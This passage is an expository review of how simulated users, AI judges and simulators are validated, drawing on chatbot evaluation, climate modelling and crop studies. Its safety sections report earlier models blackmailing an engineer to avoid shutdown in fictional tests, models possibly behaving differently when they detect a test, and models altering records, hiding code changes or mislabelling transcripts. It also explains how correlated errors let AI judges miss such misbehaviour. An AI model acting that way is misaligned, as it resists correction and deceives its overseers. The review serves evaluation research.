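| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 3.8 |
| Average | 92.7 | 76.0 | 16.7 |

Writing style accounts for over 40% of the gap, and some style differences, such as how often the customer uses a dash, probably have no effect on the agent. For someone who only wants to know how often an agent succeeds, the comparison of success rates matters most, and the best simulators came close to people on that measure. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent's success rates differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 points between two groups of people.

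But most of the remaining errors make the agent look more successful than it is. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, more often with most of the general-purpose models, and 77.8% of the time with the most favourable ones. The simulated customers gave the agent more information at the start, stayed polite and rarely pushed back. In one task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier typed only a name and a postcode, then couldn't say which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o explained everything in full sentences and finished in three. A developer who tested her agent with ten such simulated customers would probably get overly encouraging results from all of them.

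The four models specially trained to imitate people erred in the other direction, and the agent did worse with them than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. Combining them with the general-purpose models could therefore produce an average close to 63.6% even if none of the simulated customers were realistic.

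Asking a model to behave more like a person did not help much either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite, which brought it closer to people, but the share of its messages expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The test used only one prompt on 50 tasks, so a better prompt may well exist.

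The models also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1, which Zhou and colleagues examined most closely, rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with only three steps. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had finished the task.

A script that compares databases avoids an AI judge's leniency, but its results also differed from people's judgments. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the script marked as failures. They may sometimes have been wrong, since a customer can leave satisfied without knowing that the agent changed the wrong booking.

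### Whose customers?

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, mostly in groups of about 40, and used GPT-4o as the agent. They first found that the agent's success rate depended on which model simulated the customer. On the 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

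The comparison with people used 18 tasks of varying difficulty. Each candidate task was run five times with GPT-4o as the customer, and three were chosen for each number of successes from zero to five. This selection fixed the simulated success rate for the whole set at 50%.

| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
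| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The last column averages the gaps at the six levels of difficulty, ignoring their direction. For speakers of Standard American English, the simulator got the overall rate almost exactly right because its errors at different levels cancelled out, but it was off by an average of 13 points per level. Some of each gap is due to chance, since with about 27 conversations per group at each level, even a perfect simulator would show an average gap of roughly 7 points.

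The differences between countries could also be due to chance, but the difference between the two American dialects is better established. Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of African American Vernacular English speakers, and the difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would not have learned that her agent served one group worse.

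The two studies seem to disagree about whether simulation overstates the agent's performance. Zhou and colleagues found that it usually does. Seshadri and colleagues found that it overstates performance on easy and moderate tasks but understates it on the hardest ones. With American users, the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks it had failed all five times with the simulated customer.

Part of that second pattern comes from the way the tasks were sorted. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, which would put the task in the 0% group. If all underlying success rates were equally likely beforehand, the true rate would average 14% for tasks with no successes and 57% for those with three. The Americans' results for those two groups, 30.8% and 39.0%, each differ from these figures by more than 15 points, so sorting probably doesn't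 explain everything, though there were only three tasks at each level.

The studies' findings on overall success rates are closer than they first appear. Americans had a success rate of 45.2%, compared with 50% for simulated users, so simulation slightly overstated success there too, although five runs per task are too few to draw firm conclusions from a five-point gap. The studies also used different agents, and an agent that handles vague requests badly benefits more from simulated customers who never make them.

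Neither human baseline fully represents real customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the customer for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those in simulation. Some of the human participants may have misread their instructions. Real customers can forget an order number or change their minds, but they don't need written instructions to know what they want.

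Both studies also leave open whether simulators rank agents correctly, which matters most to people who use them for comparisons. Each study tested only one agent with human customers. If a polite, talkative simulator raised every agent's score by 10 points, the ranking would still be correct, but if it mainly helped agents that handle vague requests badly, it would favour the wrong ones. Checking this would require testing several agents with both people and simulators. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend testing agents broadly in simulation, having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, and reporting whether the ranking holds.

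### The same wrong answers

AI judges raise the same problem as simulated customers, and the evidence about them covers many more models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models answering a harder set, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

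Random choice is a weak baseline, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Even so, a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answer, so it will mark a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that every judge they tried overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer. Judges also underestimated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they would have got wrong.

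Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this favouritism with an index that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree often merely because both are usually right. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the share expected from independent models of the same accuracy, their similarity is

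$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two models that are each right 90% of the time on questions with four options would agree on about 81.3% of them if the models were independent. If they agree on 90% instead, their similarity is 0.46.

Nine judges then graded the written answers of 39 models. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for each model's accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

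Newer models have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of pairs of answers. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Some of that correlation may come from errors in the answer key. Suppose 4% of the key is wrong and two judges each misjudge 4% of the pairs independently. Both will appear to be about 92% accurate. Their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.46 even though their real mistakes are independent, because both are usually marked wrong where the key is wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping up to 10% of them at random, which hardly changed the results. But it ran that test on ten weaker judges that were wrong more than a third of the time,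 so a few bad labels made little difference. A flawed key could explain a larger share of the apparent errors when the judges are more accurate.

Judges with correlated errors can still be worth combining, though a panel helps less when one judge is much better than the rest. *SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check product labels for online shops. The 21 versions of its judges carried about as much information as 2.6 independent ones, yet the panel outperformed each judge alone. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, by contrast, the best judge did as well as the panel on one set of questions and clearly better on two others.

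Forecasts of real events avoid the answer-key problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between any two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82, so the three together would give about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters. All three also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

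These correlations exaggerate how much the models misjudge in common, because Spiro defined error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). By that definition, two people who correctly give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads have identical errors, although neither has made a mistake. Unpredictable outcomes probably don't explain all of the models' error, because the crowd of human forecasters had an average squared error of 0.084 on the same questions, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. But the crowd may have had more recent news. The shared lean towards "yes" is better evidence of a common error.

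### How much agreement is too much?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that nobody can call models too similar without first deciding how similar independent models would be. The simplest baseline uses only each model's accuracy. Jo and colleagues added the difficulty of each question, using a standard model from educational testing. The probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

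$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ reflects how easy the question is, $a_i$ is how strongly ability matters for it, and $\Phi$ converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. With this baseline, the correlations in the data that Kim and colleagues had used became much smaller, and some turned slightly negative.

That result has two possible explanations. The models may be independent, and the same questions may be hard for all of them. Or the models may be so alike that their shared errors are mistaken for difficulty, since a question is judged hard only because many models get it wrong. Jo and colleagues showed that the second can happen. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared independent, but the correlations emerged as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline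 can explain away any agreement. On the harder question set, where most of the models are openly available, the models grouped more closely by developer than by the subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the similarity is real.

The choice of baseline matters more for explaining the errors than for deciding how much to trust the judges' agreement. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard. Five judges get every easy case right, and each gets 40% of the hard cases wrong, independently of the others. Their errors would be uncorrelated against a baseline that accounts for difficulty. But all five would be wrong together on 0.5% of the cases, 16 times as often as if each judge got a random 20% of all cases wrong. Someone who doesn't know which cases are hard should discount the judges' agreement just as if they had copied one another. If she knows,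 she can trust their agreement on the easy cases and check the hard ones herself.

Questions that are hard for language models may be easy for people, so how hard people find a question may not help much in predicting where AI judges share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* sorted questions by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each one. This sorting explained only 7% of the accuracy gap between the panel of AI judges and independent judges, or 14% when the sorting was finer.

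### Data, developer or accuracy

Models from the same developer make more of the same errors, but higher accuracy can have a larger effect. In the easier of the two question sets that Kim and colleagues studied, sharing a developer raised the rate of identical errors by 2 points. The rate rose by about 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. In the harder set, a shared developer, a shared base architecture and higher accuracy each raised the rate by between 5 and 8 points.

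*SynthAVE* found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, where all the leading judges were highly accurate, sharing a developer made little difference to the correlation. It was 0.40 among three Gemini models and 0.42 among leading models from different companies.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. Higher accuracy may not directly cause this. As models improve, they stop making the careless mistakes that differed between them, and their remaining errors are concentrated in trick questions, ambiguous wording and faulty answer keys. Companies that build leading models may also use increasingly similar data and methods.

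*Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested whether further training with GRPO, a method that rewards better responses, causes judges to make more similar errors. Across three small models, the average correlation between errors fell slightly, from 0.174 before training to 0.153 after, so this kind of training does not by itself make judges' errors more alike, at least in small models.

The evidence that shared training text causes shared errors is mostly suggestive. Spiro found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' biases on five subjects and those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT existed. The models may have learned those biases from what people wrote, but five subjects are very few. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge tend to make the same errors. It lists shared training, overly literal reading and a reluctance to give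 top marks among the possible reasons, but says its data cannot separate them. The evidence lacks an experiment that trains the same model with and without certain data, as weather researchers did with tropical cyclones.

A developer can't safely assume, then, that judges from three companies will make different errors. Nor is it enough to look for the least similar judge. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

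$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If each model accepts 10% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors, where both accept the same false claim, from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces joint errors to 2.0%. In tests with 15 openly available models, choosing a partner from another family also lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different method of reading the models' judgements, joint errors rose slightly.

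Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They ask two models about a pair of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have made the same error, because both have accepted the false claim. The researcher doesn't need to know which claim that is. Suppose that out of 100 such pairs, both models accept the false claim in ten, and in six of those ten they both accept the true claim as well. The method detects only those six, so it gives a lower bound of 6% when the real shared error rate is 10%.

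The method can't detect the other four errors, because the models accepted the false claim and consistently rejected the true one. On three of the datasets, typically between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the method could prove only 2% to 11%. It also detects almost nothing in models that rarely contradict themselves, which is where developers would most like to use it. A low result therefore isn't evidence that two judges are independent.

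### Safety tests made by language models

Some safety tests use language models both to simulate users and to judge how the model under test behaves. Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher describes a behaviour she is worried about, and an automated agent, called the auditor, tests the model in long conversations with simulated users and tools. Another model, the judge, then scores the transcripts for problems such as deception or help with harmful requests. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

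Simulation lets a researcher test an idea about a model's behaviour with minutes of her own time, so she can try many more situations than she could write by hand. A person can check any reported failure by reading the transcript, but a result with no failures is harder to interpret. The auditor may never have tried the dangerous situation, the simulated people may have been too cooperative to bring it about, or the judge may have rated the bad behaviour as acceptable.

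The last of these is more likely than the judge's general accuracy suggests. A model's mistakes are not a random sample of bad actions. They tend to be actions that it considered acceptable, and a similar judge may well consider them acceptable too. If the model and the judge each misjudge a share $p$ of bad actions, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the formula from Gorbett and colleagues implies that the judge misses a share

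$$p + \rho(1 - p)$$

of the model's mistakes. With $p$ at 10% and the correlation of 0.56 that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured among leading judges, that is 60%. A much weaker judge that was wrong 34% of the time, but whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the model's, would miss about 44%. Both the weaker judge's figures come from small open models in the same paper. It would catch more of the model's mistakes than the better judge, at the price of many more false alarms.

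Those numbers come from judging pairs of answers, so they only illustrate what could happen in a safety test. They also apply only to errors of judgement. If a model deceives a user while knowing that deception is wrong, a judge from the same family may easily recognise the deception.

A different problem arises if a model knows the right behaviour but may follow it only when it thinks it is being tested. IT Brief Australia's report on Petri notes that models may detect signs of a test and change their behaviour. Complete, courteous sentences from simulated customers could be one such sign. If several simulators share that style, a model could recognise all of them, and its good behaviour in each would be weak evidence of how it treats real people.

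### Training on cases like the test

Safety tests can also share data with the model they are testing. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to stop models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, including some in which earlier models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. When the researchers trained older Claude models on cases that resembled these dilemmas, the models did better on the dilemmas but not on separate audits.

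Other training carried over better. When Kutasov and colleagues taught a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, although the training cases looked different from the test. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the research, reports that 3 million tokens (word fragments) of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like cases. It also reports that training on good responses alone cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while including the ethical reasoning behind them cut it to 3%.

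A model trained on cases that resemble its test is much like a physics engine fitted to a set of recordings and then scored on the same recordings. The good score is a real measure of performance, but only on that kind of case. A model might learn to avoid blackmail in stories about engineers and shutdowns without becoming more trustworthy in any other situation. Someone who saw only the test results could not tell it from a model that had learned something more general.

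The same score is therefore better evidence when the training cases differ from the test. According to Anthropic's announcement of the research, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, where Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of cases. Anthropic deliberately chose training material unlike the test, with dilemmas in which the user, not the AI, has to decide what to do. The models also improved on its wider automated assessment. Both facts make it more likely that the models learned something general.

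A perfect score also means the test can no longer reveal differences between models, so finding new problems requires new situations. In a follow-up published in summer 2026, Anthropic described a broad search through other simulated workplaces. Leading AI models still misbehaved, for example by altering records, hiding a code change or deliberately mislabelling a transcript.

The wider audits also have a weakness, because language models write and judge them too. If the same family of models writes both the training stories and the audit scenarios, the two may resemble each other even if nobody copied any cases. Keeping the test files out of the training data doesn't prevent this, because a model can generate the same kind of dilemma for both.

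## What makes a test independent of the calibration data?

Many climate scientists think it obvious that modellers must test a model on different data from the data they used to build it. Randall and Wood wrote in 2007 that if modellers have tuned a model to match an observed quantity, the match "cannot be used to build confidence in that model". In *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, the philosophers Steele and Werndl (2013) argue that this rule is wrong as it stands, because the same data can both calibrate a model and support it. If they are right, the developer's recordings of upright bottles may be stronger evidence than the rule allows.

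### Using data twice

Steele and Werndl treat a simulator with an unknown parameter, such as friction, as a family of simulators, one for each possible value. To calibrate it, a builder works out which members of the family make the recordings most probable. This is an ordinary test of hypotheses against evidence, and nobody disputes that the recordings support some members over others.

The dispute is about whether the recordings can also support the family as a whole. Let $E$ be the recordings, $M$ a family and $M_k$ its members. The probability of the recordings under the family is an average over the members:

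$$P(E \mid M) = \sum_k P(E \mid M_k)\,P(M_k \mid M)$$

The second factor is how plausible each member was before anyone looked at the recordings. If this average is higher for one family than for another, the recordings support the first over the second. In an invented example with two physics engines and three equally plausible friction values, the probabilities of the recordings might be:

| Friction | Engine A | Engine B |
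|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| High | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.14 | 0.023 |

Medium friction fits the recordings best in both engines, and the recordings also favour engine A by six to one. Climate scientists sometimes use the same data both to calibrate models and to compare them, without saying so. In a 2002 study that Steele and Werndl reconstruct, Harvey and Kaufmann used past temperatures to narrow down the climate's sensitivity and the cooling from air pollution. They also used the same temperatures to compare models that included only human influences on the climate with models that included natural ones too. All the best-fitting versions included both kinds of influence.

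The philosopher John Worrall defends the stricter rule. He holds that data used to set a theory's free parameters support the resulting version over other versions, but don't support the general theory. Ptolemy's followers could adjust his system until it reproduced the planets' occasional backward motion, so the match is only weak evidence for the system. The backward motion follows from the basic geometry of Copernicus's system, so it supports that system more strongly.

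*Model-Selection Theory* (Steele and Werndl 2016) shows that Worrall is right about some cases. It compares two formulas, $z = ax + by + c$ and $z = dx + ey^2 + f$, assuming no measurement error. Each has three free parameters, so three measurements are enough to fix them. Both formulas then fit those measurements perfectly, so the fit can't show which is correct. The fourth measurement is 10. The first formula predicts exactly 10 and the second predicts 11.1, so only the fourth measurement separates them.

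How much a good fit counts as evidence for a model depends on how easily the model could have fitted other data. Suppose a third engine has 30 equally plausible friction settings, and the recordings have a probability of 0.30 under one of them and practically zero under the rest. Its best fit is as good as engine A's, but its average across all 30 is only 0.01, so the recordings favour engine A by 14 to one. A large video generator is closer to the third engine than to engine A because it could have learned almost any set of recordings. A good score on its own training clips is therefore very weak evidence, and Worrall's rule is a sensible default for world models.

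Steele and Werndl do not allow counting the same evidence twice. If the recordings favour engine A by six to one, scoring both engines on them again does not raise the ratio to 36 to one. This mistake is easy to make when the first use is hidden. For example, if builders tried ten contact models and dropped the eight that fitted badly, the other two fit well partly because they were selected for it.

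The developer needs data that can distinguish between the engines, and this matters more than whether the data were used for calibration. Steele and Werndl point out that data cannot favour either of two hypotheses if both give the data the same probability. If two engines differ only on fallen bottles, recordings of upright bottles therefore cannot favour either engine, whether the recordings are new or were used for fitting.

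Even when the data favour engine A over engine B, both could still be wrong. To judge engine A against every alternative, the developer would need the probability of her recordings given "some engine nobody has thought of", which she cannot calculate. Some climate scientists think this problem is small for forecasts, and others think it is overwhelming.

A useful test has to meet two requirements. There must have been no opportunity to fit the simulator to the test's answers, and the test's result must depend on whether the simulator is right about the condition in question. Separating the test data from the calibration data ensures only the first.

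### What climate scientists have tried

Scientists can't yet check a climate projection for 2100 against observations, as forecasters can with a weather forecast within days. Katzenberger and colleagues note that scientists therefore have to judge such projections by how well the models reproduce the past and present, assuming that a model that does this badly will also project the future badly. Scientists have several methods for trying to learn more from the past than a simple score shows.

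One is to give models unequal votes. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, calculate the weight of model $i$ as

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2}}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} e^{-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2}}$$

and then rescale the weights so that they add up to one. $D_i$ is the model's distance from the observations, so the top of the fraction rewards accuracy. $S_{ij}$ is its distance from model $j$, and the bottom of the fraction roughly counts how many times the model appears in the ensemble. Two identical models with no other close relatives get half a vote each, so adding a copy changes nothing.

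The two settings, $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_S$, determine what counts as close. With a very large $\sigma_D$, all models count as about equally accurate, and with a very small one, a few models get nearly all the weight. Knutti and colleagues set $\sigma_D$ to 0.37, so a model at a distance of 0.8 from the observations gets about one thirty-third of the weight of a model at 0.4, if neither closely resembles another model. The correction for copies disappears if $\sigma_S$ is tiny, because every model then counts as independent, or if it is huge, because every model then counts as a copy of all the others.

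Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020) used known duplicates to set $\sigma_S$ in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*. Many institutes run the same model several times from slightly different starting conditions, and the distances between those runs show how far apart two copies can appear. A developer could similarly train one world model twice with different random seeds, then check whether her supposedly separate simulators differ from one another more than those two copies do.

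Weighting models can change their combined projection substantially. Knutti and colleagues applied it to September Arctic sea ice, where equal weights are hard to justify because some models simulate almost no ice today, while others simulate more ice in 2100 than satellites observe now. The unweighted projections were too varied to show how much ice would remain in 2100. The weighted projections indicated a nearly ice-free September under moderate emissions, with a range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres. Brunner and colleagues weighted 33 newer models, which lowered the warming expected by the end of the century under very high emissions from 4.1 to 3.7 °C.

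But weighting the models, like simply averaging them, does not remove their common error $c$. The weights are also based on observations that modellers have long known and partly tuned their models to, so a model may get a high weight because of that tuning.

### Treating a model as the truth

Climate scientists use a model-as-truth test to find out whether weighting models improves forecasts. They pick one model and treat its simulation of the past as the observed record. They weight the other models by how well they match it, combine their forecasts, and compare the result with the chosen model's simulated future, which they already have. Then they repeat this with each model as the truth.

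Such tests can detect overconfidence. Knutti and colleagues chose $\sigma_D$ so that the "true" future fell inside the predicted 90% range in about 90% of cases. Values below 0.37 made the ranges too narrow. When they kept only one model per institute, the minimum rose to 0.57, which would make the range for the real future about 20% wider. Near-copies in the ensemble had made the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because a near-copy of a model predicts it very well.

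Model-as-truth tests can also show that a measure of past performance is irrelevant to the future. Abramowitz and colleagues describe work by Herger and others, who selected models by how well they reproduced average temperatures from 1956 to 2013. In these tests, that selection also improved predictions for the rest of this century. Selecting by the temperature trend over the same years improved the fit to the past but not the predictions. Herger and others also found that choosing models purely by performance, ignoring which were related, sometimes gave a worse average than choosing at random.

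A shared error, however, is invisible to these tests. If each model's result is $x_i = T + c + e_i$, as before, and model $k$ plays the truth, the error of the forecast is

$$\sum_{i \ne k} w_i x_i - x_k = \sum_{i \ne k} w_i e_i - e_k$$

and $c$ has dropped out, as it did when the developer tried to correct one simulator with another. Abramowitz and colleagues accordingly call passing such a test necessary but not sufficient. Brunner and colleagues made theirs harder by using 27 models from the previous generation as the truth. The weighting improved the newer models' predictions by about 17% on average. That is reasonable evidence that the method works as intended, but many of the newer models descend from the older ones, so the two generations probably share errors too.

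Real observations are the only truth that does not contain $c$. Scientists can hold back part of the record, for instance by weighting the models on earlier decades and testing them on later ones. This can expose a shared error, but only if the error already appears in the later decades. Abramowitz and colleagues say the usable record is 60 years or less for most purposes, and the coming century may differ from all of it.

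Knutti and colleagues would find it much more convincing to predict the climate of 2020 from data that end in 1990, but they explain that this is rarely possible. The data before 1990 are short and often poor, and 30 years may be too little for the warming to stand out from natural variation. The prediction can also be compared with only one real outcome. Above all, modellers already know what happened after 1990 and have used it in developing their models, so the models depend on those years even if the calibration data leave them out.

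Climates of the distant past can test models under conditions very different from today's. Ice ages had different greenhouse gas levels and ice sheets, so a model that matches the 20th century only because its errors cancel could fail badly there. If all models failed in the same direction, that would be evidence of a shared error in how they respond to large changes. But scientists have to infer ice-age temperatures from natural records, and a cold climate may not test the processes that matter in a hot one. Abramowitz and colleagues report that researchers have made only limited use of such records to weight or select models. Stainforth and colleagues, whom Steele and Werndl quote, object that this evidence is not fresh either, because it has already guided the models' development.

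### Blind predictions of wheat

Crop scientists have an easier task, because they can withhold real results from the people making the predictions. In *How well do crop modeling groups predict wheat phenology*, Wallach, Palosuo and colleagues (2021) asked 27 groups to predict when the stems of two French winter wheat varieties would start to lengthen and when their ears would emerge. The groups calibrated their models on the observed dates for 14 combinations of site and year. For the eight combinations they had to predict, they received only the weather, soil and farming details. No site or year appeared in both sets.

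| Prediction for the new fields | Average error |
|---|---|
| Best group | 3 days |
| All groups | 6 to 7 days |
| Worst group | 13 days |
| Same number of days as in the calibration fields | 10 to 12 days |

Observers can only date the start of stem growth to within three or four days, so the best group did about as well as anyone could for that stage. The paper gives the groups' average error as 6.1 days in one place and seven in another. Either way, it was only a day or two worse than the 5.2 days on the calibration fields.

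Groups that fitted the calibration fields well also tended to predict the new fields well. This supports Steele and Werndl, because a good fit to data already used was evidence of good predictions on data nobody had used. Wallach and colleagues qualify this by noting that both sets of fields came from the same population, ordinary wheat farming in northern France. They call this interpolation and warn that the link may not hold when someone uses a model far outside its calibration data. Two of the eight test cases shared a weather station with calibration sites, though in different years.

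Error can increase much more on new data. Wallach and colleagues cite a study of wheat across Europe in which the error in predicting flowering rose from about eight days on the calibration data to 11 on other data, and the error for ripening rose from 10 to 19. Accuracy in ordinary French fields is also weak evidence of accuracy in a summer like that of 2003, when crop models as a group failed to predict the worst losses.

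Some comparisons of crop models proceed in stages. Groups first make blind predictions from weather, soil and farming details, then receive some measurements, such as flowering dates, and run their models again. At the last stage they also receive the yields. The blind stage shows how the models would do in a field without measurements, and the last stage shows whether their equations can reproduce the crop at all. If a model fails blind but succeeds once it has the data, it was probably missing information. If it still fails, its equations are probably wrong. The developer could learn the same about her simulators by testing them on fallen bottles before and after adding recordings of fallen bottles to their training.

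### When a common procedure makes models agree

To reduce the disagreement caused by different calibration methods, 19 teams tried a common protocol on the two French varieties and an Australian one. Each team had already calibrated its model in its usual way, so the protocol could be compared directly with usual practice.

Under the protocol, a team first fits a few parameters that shift the predicted dates by similar amounts in every field, such as the warmth a variety needs before its ears emerge. This removes most of the average error. The team then tries other parameters one at a time, and keeps each only if it improves the fit by more than a set penalty for added complexity. For sites and years outside the calibration data, the protocol reduced the spread between teams by the 22% mentioned earlier, and their average prediction error by 11%.

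These improvements help anyone who relies on a single model, but the median of all the teams' predictions became no more accurate. Its error was 5.7 days with the usual methods and 5.8 with the protocol. The protocol brought the teams' predictions closer together by removing errors that were already cancelling out in the median, but it did not reduce the error they shared.

By the earlier formula, this makes the remaining errors more alike. Suppose the common error and the teams' own errors had equal variance at first, so that the correlation $r$ was 0.5. If the teams' own errors shrink by 22% and the common error stays the same, $r$ rises to 0.62. Someone who judged the predictions by their agreement would become more confident without any new field evidence. The protocol also could not help where data were missing. No team had data on when the seedlings emerged, and the spread in those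 predictions hardly changed.

The same could easily happen with AI simulators. If every laboratory adopted the same recipe for adapting video models to robots, their simulators would probably improve and certainly agree more. The developer should welcome the improvement but attribute the extra agreement to the shared recipe.

### Five tests of a simulator

The climate and crop examples suggest ranking tests of AI simulators by how far each test is from the calibration data. The table applies this ranking to the developer's question about fallen bottles.

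| Test data | Fallen bottles in the test | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The calibration recordings | None | Failure to fit the recorded cases |
| Held-out recordings from the same collection | None | Memorised clips |
| A new restaurant, or new users | A few, by luck | Dependence on the old tables, objects or people |
| Bottles tipped over on purpose | All | Wrong predictions about fallen bottles |
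| Sealed predictions in daily use | As many as really occur | Also errors that nobody thought to look for |

A simulator can be ruled out if it fails to reproduce even the recordings used to calibrate it. By Steele and Werndl's argument, a good score on those recordings can also help in choosing between two simple simulation engines.

She can use held-out recordings to detect a simulator that fits its data too closely. A common method is cross-validation, in which she leaves out one observation, fits the model to the rest, predicts the missing one, and repeats this for every observation. In an example from Steele and Werndl with six data points, the more complex of two formulas fits all six better, but its average error on the left-out points is 19.0, compared with 13.8 for the simpler one. Cross-validation assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, so the score doesn't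 show whether the simulator handles fallen bottles correctly.

Next she could run paired trials in a restaurant that contributed nothing to the recordings. The French wheat study was this kind of test, as are tests of a customer-service agent with people whose dialect or country the simulated customers represent poorly. If 2% of the new restaurant's tables have a fallen bottle, 50 trials have a 64% chance of including at least one. That is much better than no chance, but she would still be relying on luck to learn what she wants to know. If the staff always stand the bottles up before the robot arrives, even a thousand trials would not include a fallen one.

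It takes much less work to tip the bottles over herself. She records what each simulator predicts for 20 tables with fallen bottles, ideally arranged by a colleague who has not seen the simulators' results, and then runs the robot. At 2.4 minutes of work per trial, this takes 48 minutes. Her five simulated passes had left a 9.1% risk that the policy was unsafe. If an unsafe policy fails one time in ten with a fallen bottle, 20 clean trials would cut that risk to 1.2%, and if it fails half the time, they would cut the risk to nearly zero.

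Twenty successes would still not show that failures are rare, because they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%. The trials also cover only the situations the tester thought of. If she tipped over dry plastic bottles, she has not tested a wet glass one leaking across the table.

If the simulators are wrong, she can add the new recordings to their training data, but she then needs different fallen bottles to test whether the correction worked. A public benchmark also becomes calibration data once developers choose designs by their scores on it, even if no test case enters the training data.

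Sealed predictions would give her something close to the weather forecasters' routine. Before the robot starts on a table, the software saves the simulator's prediction, the opening image, the simulator version and the rule for judging success in a form nobody can alter later. Conditions the developer never imagined will then turn up in proportion to how common they are. Comparing forecasts with outcomes can also expose faults in the underlying data. Katzenberger and colleagues mention a forecasting ensemble whose odd predictions of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, led researchers to unknown flaws in the reconstruction of past weather used to make them.

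This test has drawbacks that the others avoid. Real customers are at the table when the robot fails, so it makes sense only after a policy has done well in the earlier tests. It is also slow for rare conditions. If 2% of tables have a fallen bottle, a robot that clears 50 tables a day would meet about one a day and need nearly three weeks to match the 48 minutes of deliberate trials. A condition that affects one table in 10,000 would come up about once in 200 days, by which time the company may have replaced the policy. The developer should therefore deliberately set up any danger she can name, and sealed predictions are most valuable for the dangers she has not thought of.

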